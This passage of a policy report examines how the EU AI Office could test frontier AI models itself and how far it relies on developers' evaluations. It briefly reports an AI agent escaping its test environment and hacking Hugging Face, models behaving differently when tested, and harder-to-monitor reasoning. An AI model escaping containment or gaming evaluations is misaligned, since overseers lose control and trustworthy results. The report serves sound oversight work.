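If the Office ran its own tests, it could check a company's results and would depend less on the company's judgement. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. The Office would have to make the same choices in its own evaluation, so it would have its own to compare with the company's.

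### The legal route

*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Office evaluate a model to check whether the provider is meeting its duties, but only if the information the Commission demanded under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without requesting documents first. The Act mentions a qualified alert, which is a warning from the Scientific Panel, as a particular reason for such an investigation, but the Office can start one without an alert.

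The Office has already taken the step before a compliance evaluation. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the Office judged the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient. If their formal answers are also insufficient, the Office could move on to an evaluation.

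The Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives from the member states, before any evaluation. The Board has no veto, so France, for example, could object to a test of a Mistral model but could not stop it.

The Office may then choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures. This could save time, because testers who know which tools the company used can set up their own tests faster. A company could also use the dialogue to stall, since Article 92 doesn't limit how long it can last.

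Finally, the Commission requests access. It must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and warn the provider of the fine for refusing. The maximum fine is the same as for other breaches.

The Office's power to test a model before its release is less certain. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can do this, and Article 92 doesn't mention release. But according to Constantin, lawyers say the Act's research exemption puts a company's testing phase outside the Office's powers. The duty to reduce risks from a model's development suggests otherwise, and only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

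### What the Commission can demand

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the enforcement powers themselves. Each access decision must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline. The Commission can ask for:

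- access through an API, the interface through which customers' software sends prompts to a model
- internal access of the kind that the provider's employees have
- the source code
- the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with the model

Testers can learn different things at each level of access. Over an API, they might find that a model refuses to help with a dangerous task, but not whether it could have helped. With the weights, they could train the model to stop refusing and then measure how well it can help. The regulation also forbids technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A safety filter that blocked every question about biology would probably count as such a constraint.

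The Commission may set minimum standards for the speed and volume of access, which matter a great deal for long tests. If each run of a hacking test takes eight hours, the roughly 300 runs needed to catch a behaviour that occurs in one of every 100 runs would take 2,400 hours of model time. The test would take 20 days if the company allows five runs at once, or one day if it allows 100.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the company could read the Office's private questions and train its next model on them. But companies also use these logs to notice when a model misbehaves, so the Office has to watch for misbehaviour itself when logging is off.

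The regulation lets the Commission appoint outside experts in three ways. It can publish a call for applications and keep a standing list of suitable people, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or buy the work through public procurement. The provider may object that an expert isn't independent or otherwise fails the Act's criteria, but the Commission can end an appointment on these grounds only if the provider proves them "manifestly and unequivocally".

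| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provider gives access | Set in each decision; the Commission may extend it if the provider asks with reasons before it expires |
| The evaluation itself | None |
| Provider replies to preliminary findings that could lead to a fine | At least 21 days |
| Commission imposes a fine | 5 years from the conduct, or from its end if it continues; each investigative step restarts the clock, up to 10 years plus any time in court |
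| Commission collects the fine | 5 years from the date the decision becomes final |

The March 2026 draft gave providers at least 14 days to reply to preliminary findings, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), and the final text added a week. This small delay matters less than the open-ended deadline for access, which lets the company negotiate over each request.

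Fining a company for refusing access doesn't give the Office the model. In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must show a prima facie infringement (one apparent on a first look) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Refusing access would count as the infringement. But the Commission would have to show the risk without testing the model, so it would need other evidence, such as a serious incident.

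### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

The Panel is meant to be one source of such evidence. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists 60 members, who serve renewable 24-month terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair. Most members work in universities. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, ranging from cyberattacks to measuring computing power (European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025)).

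At least four-fifths of the Panel's members must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Eleven of the current members are from elsewhere, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Miles Brundage of the United States. The Panel therefore lets the Office consult people it could not hire as staff because of their nationality.

Applications to join the Panel closed in September 2025, but it first met only shortly before enforcement began in August 2026. The Office therefore had no working Panel for most of the first year in which providers had duties under the Act. The Panel later held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

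A qualified alert warns the Office that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members may start to prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time.
2. At least a simple majority of the Panel, 31 of the 60 members, must vote for it.
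3. The Panel sends its reasons and evidence through a secure interface.
4. The Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand measures from the provider. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert.
5. If the Office acts, it first informs the AI Board, and the Panel's secretariat appoints one lead expert, the rapporteur, and two contributors to advise on the measures.

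The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information, which delays the start, but two weeks is still fast for the Commission.

Writing a well-founded alert is harder. Panel members don't automatically see Model Reports. An appointed rapporteur can ask the Office to demand documents from a provider, but needs the support of a third of the Panel, or 20 members, and must show that the task is impossible without the documents. The Office may refuse. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors can read the documents. At least 31 people would then have to vote on an alert based on documents that about three of them have seen. It is easier to win support for an alert when the evidence is already public, but then the Office may well know about the risk already.

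The Panel's time is also limited. The Office pays members only for work as a rapporteur or contributor on a task it has requested. That wording implies that members who prepare an alert on their own initiative receive only expenses. The regulation sets no daily rate or maximum number of days, so the limits are the Commission's budget and the members' other jobs.

A typical Panel task has three paid experts. If each spent ten days on it, the Office would gain 30 person-days, less than half of the 69 that its own staff could give a Model Report in the middle case above. National authorities can also ask for the Panel's help with their own supervision. The Panel can answer hard questions or review a test design, but it can't replace a team that runs tests every week.

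### The contractors

The Office has hired outside companies for regular testing. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six lots. Five cover one type of risk each, and the sixth covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, and bids were due by 25 August 2025 (BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*).

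The values in the table come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post that encouraged AI safety groups to bid. "Not confirmed" means the lead contractor's name could not be established.

| Lot | Value | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
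| Cyberattacks | €2 million | Capgemini (lead), Wavestone, LNE |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not confirmed |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead not confirmed; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risk | About €2.3 million together with the next lot | Technopolis Group and collaborators |
| Software for testing agents | See above | Not confirmed |

For each type of risk, the tender covers workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and at what level of capability it becomes likely. It also covers new tests that only the Commission can see, a standard procedure for assessing risk, regular briefings, and complex evaluations on demand. The exact tasks vary by lot.

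Capgemini is a large French consultancy, Wavestone is another consultancy, and LNE is France's national measurement and testing laboratory. Their consortium will model cyber threats, build evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments when the Office asks for them, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. ITPro also suggests the work could lead to compulsory audits before powerful models are deployed. The Act doesn't require the Office's approval before a release, so a general requirement for such audits would probably need new legislation.

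The consortium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk consists mostly of AI safety specialists. It will work with the Office for three years and deliver threat models, tests and assessments of frontier models (FAR.AI Staff, 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). SecureBio will contribute its Virology Capabilities Test, write new tests for threats that current ones miss, and measure how well human experts do on them (SecureBio, 2026). It had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU gains an experienced supplier, but if SecureBio overlooks a threat, the EU and the US may both miss it.

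The €1.8 million for this lot comes to €600,000 a year, or €100,000 for each of the six organisations if they share it equally, which is slightly less than the EU will pay a single AD8 specialist. The money can buy good tests and some expert time, but probably not a thorough evaluation of every major release.

### What a serious evaluation needs

**Test sets.** Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may only show that the model has seen the answers. The Office needs private questions and human scores on them, because a model's score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing what an expert would get. The contractors are supposed to supply both the questions and the human scores. The known consortium for biological risk began only in February 2026, and it is unclear how many of its tests are ready.

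**Secure computing.** The Commission is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment, citing a report by Heise. The Commission gave no details when asked, so the environments' size, location and opening date are unknown.

Such an environment has to prevent both escape by the model and theft by outsiders. One of the incidents behind the Office's information requests began when an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If the Office tests models for the same abilities, it runs the same risk, and it has less experience containing them. If it also asks for the weights, it becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal them. When a journalist asked in May 2026 what safeguards the Commission was preparing for access to such models,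 its spokesman offered no specifics (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*).

The Office could avoid part of this problem by testing on the company's own infrastructure, which the regulation allows. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the labs, and the Office has sought experts' views on embedded evaluations (European Commission's *Call for participants*). But the Office would have more trouble keeping its tests secret on the company's machines.

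**Elicitation skill.** Testers must try many approaches before they conclude that a model can't do something. If the Office's score were lower than the company's, the most likely explanation would be weaker elicitation by the Office. A higher score would mean that the company had underestimated its model. At least one member of the AI Safety unit came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which does this work routinely, and FAR.AI specialises in it. The Office probably has enough skill for a credible test in some fields, but there is too little public evidence to say which.

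The Office has the strongest expert support on cyberattacks, from its own specialists, the Capgemini consortium and ENISA. For biological risk, as far as is publicly known, it relies on SecureBio and the Panel. Its expertise on loss of control is the hardest to judge, because the lead contractor isn't confirmed and the science is still new.

Testing a model takes time because testers have to connect it to their tools, run the tests, read long transcripts and check surprising results. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help, also requires volunteers and a safe substitute for the task. If access takes four weeks, preparation two, the tests and reading three, and the write-up two, the total is 11 weeks. If the provider releases a new model or a full update every three months, as in the middle case above, the results would arrive just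 before the next release. A team of six working for the seven weeks after getting access would use 210 person-days, about three times what the unit could spend on reading the Model Report.

The Office will therefore have to choose which models to test and how thoroughly. It has worked on this problem with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and they co-authored a paper in *Science* on how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risk without excessive burden (Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026)). They also run the Panel's secretariat together. The Centre's scientists could be useful as reserve testers, but its known role so far is in research and support.

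ENISA has more direct experience. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that it received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's launch on 3 September and, after a long wait, Anthropic's Mythos 5 later that month. A Commission spokesman has said that the EU has access to most of the latest models and that ENISA, among others, tests them (Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*). The power to demand access comes from Article 92, although Clubic presents ENISA's testing as one of the first practical uses of Article 55, which sets out providers' duties. Anthropic had agreed in principle to give access in June, before the Commission could have forced it to. The EU will learn something about cyber risk from these tests, but not how the models do on biology or manipulation, or how a company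 would respond to a formal demand for access.

### Conflicts of interest

People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for or with the companies that build them, but the Act requires outside experts who carry out an evaluation to be independent of every AI provider. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, but it doesn't make any of these ties an automatic disqualification.

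The Commission will need this flexibility, because it would lose much of the available experience if it excluded every organisation that a developer had ever paid. But a company that earns more from AI developers than from the Commission has a reason not to annoy the developers. The Commission will need to be particularly careful with consultancies, because advising clients on AI often means working with the firms that sell it. The AI For Developing Countries Forum, a non-profit, told ITPro that the cyber project's success depends partly on whether its audits can resist regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its own regulator. The Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

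Panel members face a clearer rule. During their term, they can't be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Their public declarations of interest go back five years and cover employment, advisory roles and research funding.

The rule does not cover ties to the Office or its contractors. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, is on the Panel. Members in his position could in principle vote for an alert that led the Office to order an evaluation from their own organisation. The Panel's secretariat is responsible for managing such conflicts and could ask the member to stay out of the discussion. In November 2026 the list of members also included Alessandro Abate, presumably the same person as the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. If so, he advises the Office while sitting on a panel that is supposed to give it independent warnings.

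Contractors can also have a stake in their own earlier work. Technopolis Group helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice and now develops evaluations to support enforcement of the AI Act. It knows the material well but may be slow to notice a weakness in rules it helped produce. The 2026 regulation partly addresses this by also requiring the Commission to consider whether an expert has carried out evaluations for it before.

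### Do contractors build the Office's own skill?

The tender should leave the Office better able to test models itself, because the Office keeps the private tests, the standard procedure and the reporting template, and its staff take part in the workshops that define the risks. The Office also intends to do some testing in-house. A recruitment notice of July 2026 lists building benchmarks and "executing model and system evaluations" among the tasks new staff may have (European Commission).

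But written tests don't preserve everything testers know. Much of the skill is recognising when a model failed because its tools were badly set up, or solved a task by cheating. People learn this by running tests and reading hundreds of transcripts. If contractors did all of that and the Office received only a summary, its staff would become good at managing contracts rather than testing models. They would then depend on a contractor's report much as they depend on a company's Model Report, although the contractor has less reason to play down a risk.

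The Office will also need harder questions every year or so, because once a model scores 95% on a test, that test can measure little further improvement in the next model. The contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk runs until about early 2029, and after that the Office will need a new tender or its own test writers.

Both arrangements can work together if employees sit beside the contractors and run part of each evaluation. A good check would be whether the staff can repeat a contractor's test on a new model without help and explain the results. The AI Safety unit also has a steady flow of reports to read, so the Office would have to reserve time for this practice, which is probably the easiest work to postpone in a busy month.

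## How far does the Office rely on developers' own evaluations?

Unless the AI Office uses its power to test a model, most of its evidence about that model's dangerous abilities comes from tests that the developer designed, ran and scored. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says these tests are meant to determine whether a model could increase risks to public safety, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. The developer makes a series of decisions from designing a test to describing its result in the Model Report, and several of them can change the conclusion even though the model stays the same.

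### From a test to a sentence in a report

A company that wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus starts with a risk model, which describes how the harm would happen and at which steps most attackers would fail. The company might decide that the main obstacle is working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. If the real obstacle is getting the materials, even a perfect test of laboratory skill would reveal little about the risk.

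The company then writes 100 questions about failed experiments and finds that virologists answer 60% of them correctly. Watching volunteers work in a laboratory with the model's help would have been closer to the real danger, but it would have taken months.

Next, the company decides how hard to work on elicitation. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, recommended giving the model at least some extra training in following instructions and using tools, plus the best available software around it. METR called this advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", so a company that did less could argue that no firm standard existed.

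A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a hard question in 20% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The company could report either figure. The higher one is more relevant if an attacker could tell which of the ten answers was right, and the company also has to judge whether an attacker could.

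The company must also choose how to score refusals. Say the model gets 45 of the 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and refuses the other 30. Its score is 45% if refusals count as failures, 64% if the company leaves them out, and 75% if they count as successes. Only the first is below the virologists' 60%. Martino Lena points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. This is the cautious option, because it is more likely to overstate an ability than to miss one. But it would mislead a reader who compared Astra's score with one from a company that counted refusals as failures.

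The company also decides when to stop testing. A low score shortly before launch could mean that the model is safe or that the testers needed more time. Companies may also check alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones. They would then be more likely to miss errors that make a model look safe than errors that make it look dangerous.

The company compares the final score with a threshold it set itself. Some companies reserve the right to accept more risk if other models on the market already pose it. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office told signatories in July 2026 that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure. The Office can therefore narrow a provider's discretion without changing the Code.

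Finally, the provider writes up the result. It could accurately describe the 45% score as "below expert level" without mentioning the 30 refusals. The Code requires the provider to explain how it ran and scored the test, so an attentive reader should be able to find the refusals. A test that the provider considered but never ran is harder to notice.

### Why a low score can mislead

A model can get a low score because it is safe or because the test is weak, so a low score on a weak test is very little evidence that the model is safe.

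Suppose the Office thinks, before seeing any results, that a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. A strong test would detect a dangerous model nine times out of ten, and a weak test three times out of ten. For simplicity, suppose a safe model always passes both. If the model passes the strong test, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.7), or about 4%. If it passes the weak test instead, the chance is still 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.7), or about 23%.

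The Office therefore needs evidence about the test as well as the score. Two useful checks are whether the test detects the ability in a model already known to have it, and whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. If the score went from 20% to 31% to 40% as they added better tools, a fourth round might well have raised it again. A score that went from 38% to 40% and stayed there was probably closer to the model's limit, or at least to the limit of the testers' methods.

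*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that full internal reports and transcripts could show whether a model performed poorly because of its real limits or because it was tested inadequately. The five random samples from each evaluation might reveal a broken tool but probably not a rare failure.

Models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

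Some of these problems affect all testers, including the Office. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very hard to make results meaningful outside the settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that results become more variable when testers move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several agents working together. The Office should therefore be wary of treating any single score as a measurement of risk, even one from a company it trusts.

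### How good is developers' reporting?

There is now reasonable agreement about what a good report of a test should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. The standard covers what a test measures, how the developer conducted it and how the results influenced decisions. Charnock and colleagues note that work like this lets developers describe their tests more thoroughly without publishing information that poses a security risk. Developers have even less reason to withhold such details from the Office, which must keep them confidential.

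Government institutes have reached similar conclusions. The UK's AI Security Institute describes practices agreed by an international network. Others should be able to replicate a reported result, and testers should check quality, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to state why they developed a test and in which contexts its results apply. The document cites a blog post by the AI Office's safety unit on the risks and opportunities that tests address. At least some of the Office's staff have therefore thought about what makes a test informative.

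Developers' documents often fall short of these standards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies' safety frameworks and found that they worked better as internal tools than as a means for outsiders to hold the companies to account, for three reasons. Discretionary language limits what a regulator can verify. Companies put off specifying important details, so nobody can assess them before a risk appears. Companies also document their internal governance poorly, which makes it harder to trust that they will carry out their commitments consistently. The study found that higher scores were achievable.

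A company that promises "we will apply appropriate safeguards" can hardly break its promise, because it decides what is appropriate. It could send the Office a long and accurate Model Report that gave a reviewer no definite standard to check it against.

Outside assessments have not yet made up for this. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best of them lack features that are standard in more established industries. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

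Model Reports may be better than the public evidence suggests, because the Code requires them to include more detail than companies have to publish. But outsiders cannot check whether companies supply that detail, and the Office had not published an assessment of the reports' quality by the end of November 2026.

### What developers can do that outsiders can't

Developers are well placed to run most of the tests. Their engineers know how they trained the model, which techniques improve its performance and where earlier versions failed. They can test it every week during training, while outsiders often see it only shortly before release. Developers also have the computing power. Even METR relies on companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for access to models and for the tokens, or units of model use, it needs for its evaluations.

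Developers can also examine and alter a model's inner workings. According to Charnock and colleagues, these "white-box" methods have been the most useful for finding harmful behaviour and hidden weaknesses in open models, but as of January 2026 external evaluators had not tried them on closed ones. If the Office ignored developers' tests, it would lose some of the best evidence available.

Some companies have also published findings that made them look worse. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI's system card for Astra disclosed that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that monitoring was less reliable. But OpenAI alone decided how to respond. It released the model anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment (how well its goals match what its developers intend) as the main safeguard.

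It is hard to tell from a report alone whether a developer has disclosed all its bad results. A company that publishes two of its five bad results would appear open about problems, as would one that publishes everything it finds. To tell them apart, the Office would need records of the tests left out of the report, or an outsider who had access to them.

### The duty to bring in outsiders

The Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. This does not apply if the model is a "similarly safe or safer model", or if the signatory fails to find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

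The first exception partly defeats the purpose of requiring outside testing, because a provider can avoid it by using its own tests to show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. If those tests are weak, nobody outside the company will find out at that stage. The second exception could apply often, because there are few experienced evaluators and several companies may want them in the same month.

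According to Mondaq, the Office asked companies about independent external evaluations, among other subjects, in its first formal requests for information in August 2026.

Once a provider has found an evaluator, the Code requires "appropriate" access, information and time. It gives a number only for time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. For access and information, it refers to best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" processes. To make these terms concrete, Charnock and colleagues reviewed public evaluation reports, existing standards and research on open models, and proposed three levels, each including everything in the one before it.

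| | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, versions that don't refuse, safety filters off | System prompt, dangerous topics in the training data, the company's statements about its own results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities behind its answers | Detailed methods of the company's own tests, settings for tools | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
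| AL3 | Ability to view and change the model's internal states | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

These differences in access affect what an evaluator can find. Suppose a model gives a certain short, dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average. With prompts alone, an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With access to the probabilities behind the model's words, the evaluator could estimate from a single run how likely the answer is. Training the model further can also bring out abilities that its safety training has hidden.

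Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code and AL2 as clearly within companies' reach, though they acknowledge that the Code can be read differently. They also relied on public information, so some evaluators may have had better access than that information shows.

Companies have sometimes given external evaluators much less than the 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the Act's duties for providers had begun to apply, though an exception may have covered it. A week leaves little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

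Longer access has drawbacks too. A company would need a nearly finished model a month before release, and if it kept improving the model during that month, customers would use a different version from the one the evaluator tested. More access also increases the chance that trade secrets or ways around the safeguards will leak. Charnock and colleagues think companies can limit these risks with secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts, as other industries do.

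Evaluators also depend on the company for information they can't check. In one case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is better than nothing, but readers must still trust the same company whose claims the evaluation was supposed to test.

### Who counts as a qualified evaluator?

The Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, because providers could hire a lenient evaluator if it accepted any outside report as independent evidence. It presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission. Evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

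The participants liked the proposal but raised concerns and suggested changes, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office selected them partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them will probably be scored under the system they helped shape. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, but the Office will have to be careful about which suggestions it accepts.

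The scores would cover evaluators that companies engage. The European Commission said it didn't intend the workshop to set requirements for the Scientific Panel or for experts the Commission appoints. In October, it published its current views and said they could change.

A scoring system would help the Office decide how much weight to give an outside report, but it would need to score the terms of each engagement as well as the organisation. A highly qualified evaluator with one week and a list of approved questions may find less than an average one with a month and free choice of questions.

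### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation is meant to improve those terms. The European Commission defines it as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. On 27 November 2026, the Commission invited proposals for an online workshop in January 2027, and gave as examples a paper from GovAI and a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. The Forum also has a standard for external evaluations, AEF-1, under which evaluators should get enough technical access to assess whatever they are testing.

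The GovAI paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators might need to work inside AI companies, because many risks depend on how a company uses and governs its models internally, while most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface before release. It recommends that they first examine how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the company's models are aligned. It also recommends that they work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate urgent concerns.

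This could fill a gap in the Office's knowledge, because a model that never reaches the market may not need a Model Report of its own. An embedded evaluator could see such a model months before the Office received any document about it.

OpenAI provided an early example of how a company might interpret the idea. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company would notice. A blog post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms of Apollo's agreement. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the limits on contact with staff. The table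 lists these terms beside the questions in the Office's call.

| Issue | The Office's call | Apollo's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which internal models, logs, training data and incident records should evaluators see? | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Staff | Employee-like access is part of the definition | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts it |
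| Duration | Continuous, fixed-term or periodic? | Four months, with a team of six |
| Publication | What may evaluators publish about their methods, their findings and any access the company refused? | Two reports, including the questions that Apollo couldn't assess |
| Redaction | On what grounds, and for how long may a provider delay publication? | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

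If all six people work full-time for four months, Apollo will spend about 440 person-days on this one subject. That is more than six times what the AI Safety unit could spend on a whole Model Report in the middle case above.

The terms on information from staff are weaker. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's report that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Without those messages, the organisations had less access than an employee would.

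OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It is right that there are no standards yet, and the Office's workshop could help to create them. If the Office defines "employee-like" before other companies sign similar agreements, those companies will find it harder to use the term for something narrower.

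CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, whichever account is right.

### When the company chooses and pays

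An external evaluator can correct some of the weaknesses of self-evaluation. It can repeat a test with better elicitation, notice a broken tool, or try an attack that the company hadn't thought of. It has less influence over the choice of risks, the threshold and the release date, and it usually has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes several incentives that could bias evaluators. Many evaluators are small, so a single client can account for much of their income. Some of their staff may hold shares in a developer they used to work for, and others may hope to work for one later. The paper cites research on financial auditing that found such incentives bias results in management's favour. It compares this to the case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from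 the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and failed to act on signs of fraud.

METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, which avoids the most obvious problem. But it still relies on companies for access to their models and free use of them, and a company can withdraw both. Even a government body can lose access. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release. No money was involved, so rules against payment would not have helped.

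Koivula and Tlaie point to a better arrangement in Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. More than 20 business owners founded an association that inspected and insured boilers, so it could lose money if an inspector missed a fault. An AI evaluator who misses a dangerous capability may still get another contract.

The Office can partly make up for the lack of such an arrangement. It can compare the company's own findings with any external report that accompanies the Model Report, and demand whatever is missing. It could also ask which evaluators the company approached, what it refused to show them and whether any of them withdrew. Evaluators who know that the regulator will ask these questions can more easily insist on good terms.

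METR also gives the Office technical assistance, so the Office can learn directly from people who have worked with several developers. But the Office may then ask METR for advice on an evaluation that METR itself carried out.

### Making the choices visible

Neither more evaluators nor better science would settle every disagreement, because some of the decisions described above depend on values, such as whether it is worse to overstate a danger or to miss one. Martino Lena adds that outside experts still judge a model against standards that the provider set.

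She proposes that the next revision of the Code include a public taxonomy, owned by the regulator, of the points at which companies make such choices. The taxonomy could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Providers would remain free to decide as they liked, but for each point they would state their decision and the principles behind it. The Office could then see which companies tend to make similar choices and which are consistent outliers, and ask the outliers why. It could build a first version of the taxonomy from public documents without waiting for the companies.

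The proposal would help reviewers most when they compare reports. At present, one company might mention its treatment of refusals on page 140 of its report and another might not mention it at all. With a common list, both would have to answer the same question in the same place, so a reviewer could find both answers in minutes.

A longer form would help less if a company gave vague or false answers. The discretionary language in the safety frameworks suggests that many entries would at first be standard phrases, which Office staff would have to send back. The form would also take longer to read, unless it replaced some of the free text in the Model Report. Even so, a company that counted refusals as successes for one model and as failures for the next would have to record the change, and the Office could ask why before comparing the two scores.

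## What separates an alarming capability trend from routine paperwork?

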